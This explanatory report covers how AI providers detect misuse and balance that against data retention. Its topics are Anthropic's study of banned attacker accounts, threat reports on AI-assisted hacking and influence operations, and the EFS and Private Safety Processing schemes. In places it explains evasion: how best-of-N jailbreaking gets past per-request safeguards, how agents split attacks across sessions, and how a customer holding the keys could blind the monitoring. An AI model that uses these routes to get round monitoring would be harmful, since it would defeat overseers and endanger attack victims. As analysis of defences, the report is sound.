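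Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues added the ratings because multiplying them would give zero whenever one of them was zero. An attacker who had built working malware but not yet used it might then score zero. The drawback is that a high score shows how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

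Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, which is preparation for an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, so they can't show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic detects. Even if the 832 were all the accounts it banned, it might have caught 83% of 1,000 abusive accounts or less than 1% of 100,000.

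The rise in risk is also hard to interpret. For example, if 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year, and the provider got better at catching only the higher-risk ones, the average risk among caught attackers would rise even though the mix of attackers had not changed.

| Period | Low-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
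|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 33% |
| Second half | 200 of 1,000 | 255 of 1,000 | 56% |

The share rises as much as it did in the study, though the attackers have not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of their result. They also point out that users increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour. Some of the rise is probably real, because models became much better at this work over the year, but data on banned accounts can't show how much. Later samples may over-represent dangerous users even more, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect them.

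### Faster old methods or autonomous attacks?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that criminals and spies were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to save time. It found no evidence that its models had given hackers new abilities. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably combined them elsewhere. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report, some of them for hours or days with little supervision.

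Better models explain part of the difference, but the type of product matters too. OpenAI's hacking cases involved people asking ChatGPT for text and code, while many of Anthropic's involved agents, which can run commands themselves. In the 832-account study, 80% of the users misused Claude Code.

The two companies disagree less than it seems. OpenAI looked for new abilities, while Anthropic looked at how much work the attackers had handed over to AI. Anthropic agrees that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, though it also describes a group in China that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in security products. It adds that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the attacks. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

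More autonomous attacks could be easier to detect, because an agent that runs a whole attack sends a long series of commands through the provider's servers. That gives investigators more evidence than a request to fix some code would. But such an attack may leave them only hours to act.

### How well does monitoring work?

Providers close abusive accounts, sometimes early. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to one French advertising agency and removed its account. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of the ones Anthropic identified had attracted little attention. The account's removal may be only part of the reason, since most influence operations fail to find an audience anyway. In another case, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch that a Russian operation had written with ChatGPT. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, most likely because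 the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

Shared findings help other companies. In 2025, a report from Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an influence operation on Claude to a group whose ChatGPT operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. However, the same case shows that OpenAI's action had not stopped the group.

Some groups return to the same provider. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. The operators used ChatGPT for text and other companies' tools for video. The first disruption may still have had some effect. The French government agency VIGINUM found that the campaign's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The campaign's main account on X had only 172 followers in August 2025.

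The choice of cases is a bigger problem for judging how well monitoring works overall. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Providers can't count the operations they missed, though some are discovered later, such as the radio scripts in Bangui and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. Providers could use outside tips to estimate roughly what share they catch. If outsiders reported 50 abusive operations and the provider had already flagged 30 of them, that would suggest it catches about 60% of the kinds that outsiders notice. A provider could publish this figure without revealing how its detection works.

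Outsiders can check what an operation does in public. In the Stop News case, VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the campaign's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fake. OpenAI then lowered the campaign's rating from 3 to 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6. After OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a think tank, the journalist Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. But outsiders can't tell from these checks how long a provider took to notice an account or how many similar ones it overlooked.

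A ban also does little to hinder an operation that barely depends on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. Yet the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who seemingly did not know they were working for Russians. Losing ChatGPT would slow the group's paperwork, but OpenAI's public report probably did more damage, because the employees and the news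 outlets that dealt with the centre could now find out who was behind it.

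## How long prompts are kept and who may read them

Investigations like these depend on stored chats. OpenAI had records of both the refused request about Sanae Takaichi and the progress report that the same user pasted in two weeks later, so it could connect them. A provider that deletes each prompt once the model has answered can still check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones.

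Attackers can exploit that gap. In best-of-N jailbreaking, they send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A provider that looked at all 300 together would see an account with nearly 300 blocked requests.

A running tally would expose this attacker without any stored text. The text, or at least a detailed summary of it, matters more when no single request looks bad enough to block. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitoring system has to compare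 the contents of those tasks to recognise them as parts of one attack.

Many businesses can't easily let an AI provider keep their prompts. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's non-public information or a drug company's safety reports. Even where the law lets the provider hold the data, the business may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts.

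### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI's rules for API customers let it keep abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, completions and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Approved customers can choose between two exemptions. Modified abuse monitoring keeps their content out of the logs, much as Microsoft's exemption of the same name does for Azure customers. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and overrides the setting that saves responses for later use. Some features still store data under ZDR because they can't work otherwise. For example, uploaded files and saved conversations are kept until the customer deletes them.

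Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption for certain models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing. It may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. The customer's other content stays exempt.

No exemption covers suspected child sexual abuse images. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can check it. US law requires the company to report such material.

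### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and completions for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn storage on wherever they wanted to use these models, but they could keep ZDR for older ones.

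According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company retains data because its new models are much more capable, including at harmful tasks, and because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's examples include best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags the content. A log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged content at two years.

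These controls didn't satisfy customers whose contracts had promised no storage. According to the same article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

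### Moving the records to the customer

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to continue offering ZDR. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

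Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works. Prompts and completions go into the customer's cloud storage, which the customer can encrypt with its own key. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

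Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications. Its usage rules and real-time classifiers still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. Some customers could therefore use these models for nearly three months without the stored records that Anthropic had called necessary. Anthropic may have judged that established businesses posed little risk, or it may have been unwilling to lose them. Either way, the decision weakens the case for applying the June rule to every business.

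Both systems have since moved beyond the preview stage. The EFS rollout began on November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and it is now in public beta. Pogorelec lists Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's and Google's clouds as supported, with Microsoft's to follow. OpenAI's API rules now include two forms of Private Safety Processing and refer customers to a white paper and a setup guide. One form, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, requires customers to set up their own storage. The other, Private Retention, keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's servers and bars staff from reading it unless the law requires them to.

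OpenAI reserves the right to move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention for particular models, so its promise of zero retention is less firm than the contrast with Anthropic's June rule suggested. Under EFS, "zero data retention" means that the customer, rather than Anthropic, must keep a copy of every prompt and completion for 30 days. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that this moves the mandatory copy without removing it.

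The table assumes that an EFS customer has turned on all three optional controls: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who holds the keys | What software reads | What the provider's staff can see | Who acts on an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Prompts and completions | Logged content | OpenAI |
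| OpenAI, ordinary ZDR | Nowhere after processing | Nobody | Each interaction separately | Type of activity | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer | Related interactions together | Category and severity of alert | OpenAI and customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's servers | Customer, under the August plan | Related interactions together | Category and severity of alert | OpenAI and customer |
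| Anthropic, June rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider, 30 days | Provider, or customer if eligible | Requests over 30 days | Flagged content | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, EFS | Customer's cloud, 30 days | Customer | Requests over a rolling window | No content | Customer |

### A stolen key and a dishonest customer

Suppose criminals steal a hospital's API key and use it to attack other organisations, as criminals in Anthropic's September report did with another company's key. The new systems should help by alerting the hospital's security team, which knows who normally uses the key and can ask whether anyone was working at the time. The prompts are stored in the hospital's own records, so the team can read them without showing patient data to an outsider, and then cancel the key.

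This works only if somebody responds quickly. A break-in can take only hours, so an alert that arrives on Friday evening would do little to help the next victim if nobody acts on it until Monday. The thieves may also have broken into the cloud account where the hospital keeps its records and alerts, which would let them read the alerts and perhaps delete the evidence.

If the customer is a front company set up to attack others, stopping the attackers depends on what the provider receives. An alert sent only to the customer would tell them that the software had detected them, and they could change their methods or switch to another provider.

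OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account, so it could suspend the front company without reading any prompts. Anthropic has explained what the EFS customer receives, but its announcement does not make clear whether Anthropic gets a signal too. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests that the customer may be the main recipient. Pogorelec adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. Anthropic may learn even less about misuse on those services.

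The front company would still face Anthropic's checks on individual requests, which EFS does not replace. It would also have to qualify for EFS, which might be hard for a new company, but a criminal could buy or infiltrate an established business. A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also be able to cut off the monitoring software's access. A provider could suspend service if the software suddenly lost access, though an honest customer might cause that by accident while changing its keys.

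Many cases fall between these two. If one employee of a bank misuses Claude, an alert to the bank's security team would probably reach someone other than that employee. The team also has records of who was logged in, which the provider lacks, so the customer may well be better able to investigate this kind of abuse.

Abuse spread across several companies is harder to detect. Anthropic wants to connect activity across accounts, and its software can do this within one customer's records. But if it examines each customer's storage separately, it could miss an attacker who uses one key stolen from a bank and another from a retailer. Comparing alerts might help, but only if the activity at each company is suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

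### What investigators lose

A provider that receives only the label "cyberattack, high severity" knows much less than one that can read the chats. OpenAI could not have learned from such a label the hashtag that led it to the posts about Takaichi, and Anthropic could not have learned whom to warn during the 2025 espionage campaign.

The label also doesn't show whether the activity was a crime or a security tester's authorised work. OpenAI lets customers share content with it to appeal or explain themselves. An honest tester has good reason to share it, while an abuser could refuse or send only the harmless parts. But OpenAI can't treat refusal as proof of guilt, because an innocent customer, such as a law firm, may have no right to share the text.

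Providers also lose material for improving their defences. Anthropic cannot train classifiers on EFS content, and its threat reports may contain less detail about misuse by business customers. The customer, rather than the provider, would mostly decide whether to alert the police about a planned attack, because judging whether the danger is real requires reading the conversation.

*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia on this division of work. In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia added that ZDR moves the work of investigating elsewhere rather than removing it. A large bank has people to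 do that work, but a small software company might not. Such a company could leave the review to Anthropic, because each EFS control is optional.

### Trusting software that reads everything

The DeepLearning.AI article raises the strongest privacy objection to both systems, which is that even if a company's employees can't see the text, its software may be able to. The monitoring software has to decrypt the text and read it to find a pattern. A customer-managed key can keep out a curious employee or a thief who copies the storage, but not a program that has permission to use the key. The customer therefore has to trust that this program reports only what the provider has promised.

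Technical safeguards could reduce the need for trust. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy technology team, Private Stack, discusses several in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that the operator cannot see into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. A customer could use the two together to confirm that the monitoring software is the version it has approved.

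Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. Each update changes the program the customer has checked. If the provider needs to respond to a new attack within hours, the customer may have to accept a version nobody outside the company has examined.

The DeepLearning.AI article also points out that neither company has disclosed its criteria for a "cyberattack" or for "unsafe" use. A business therefore can't predict whether its legitimate security work will trigger an alert. Providers have the same reason to hide exact thresholds as Anthropic has to hide Clio's cluster numbers, but they could safely publish how many alerts turned out to be false, by type of business.

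An independent audit could test the criteria and the privacy claims without making the details public. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared in early September, neither company had published such an audit. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. These assessors could provide an outside check on Private Safety Processing if they examine it and publish their findings.

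Courts can also demand stored records. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data. Moving the records to the customer might preserve that protection, but by September neither company had said whether a court could obtain those logs in a suit against the provider.

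The customer faces a more obvious risk, because someone suing a bank could ask the bank itself for its stored prompts, which under ordinary ZDR might never have existed. The bank would keep them for only thirty days, but a court could order it to stop deleting them. EFS is a large improvement over the June rule for a company that mainly worries about its supplier's employees reading its prompts, but one that worries about lawsuits may still prefer a model that leaves no copy anywhere.

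### Consumer accounts

Ordinary users have none of these choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the new system does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention either. Anthropic's June rule did not change its consumer plans because the company already stored those chats. A lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a personal ChatGPT account therefore has less protection than the lawyer's firm could get through the API.
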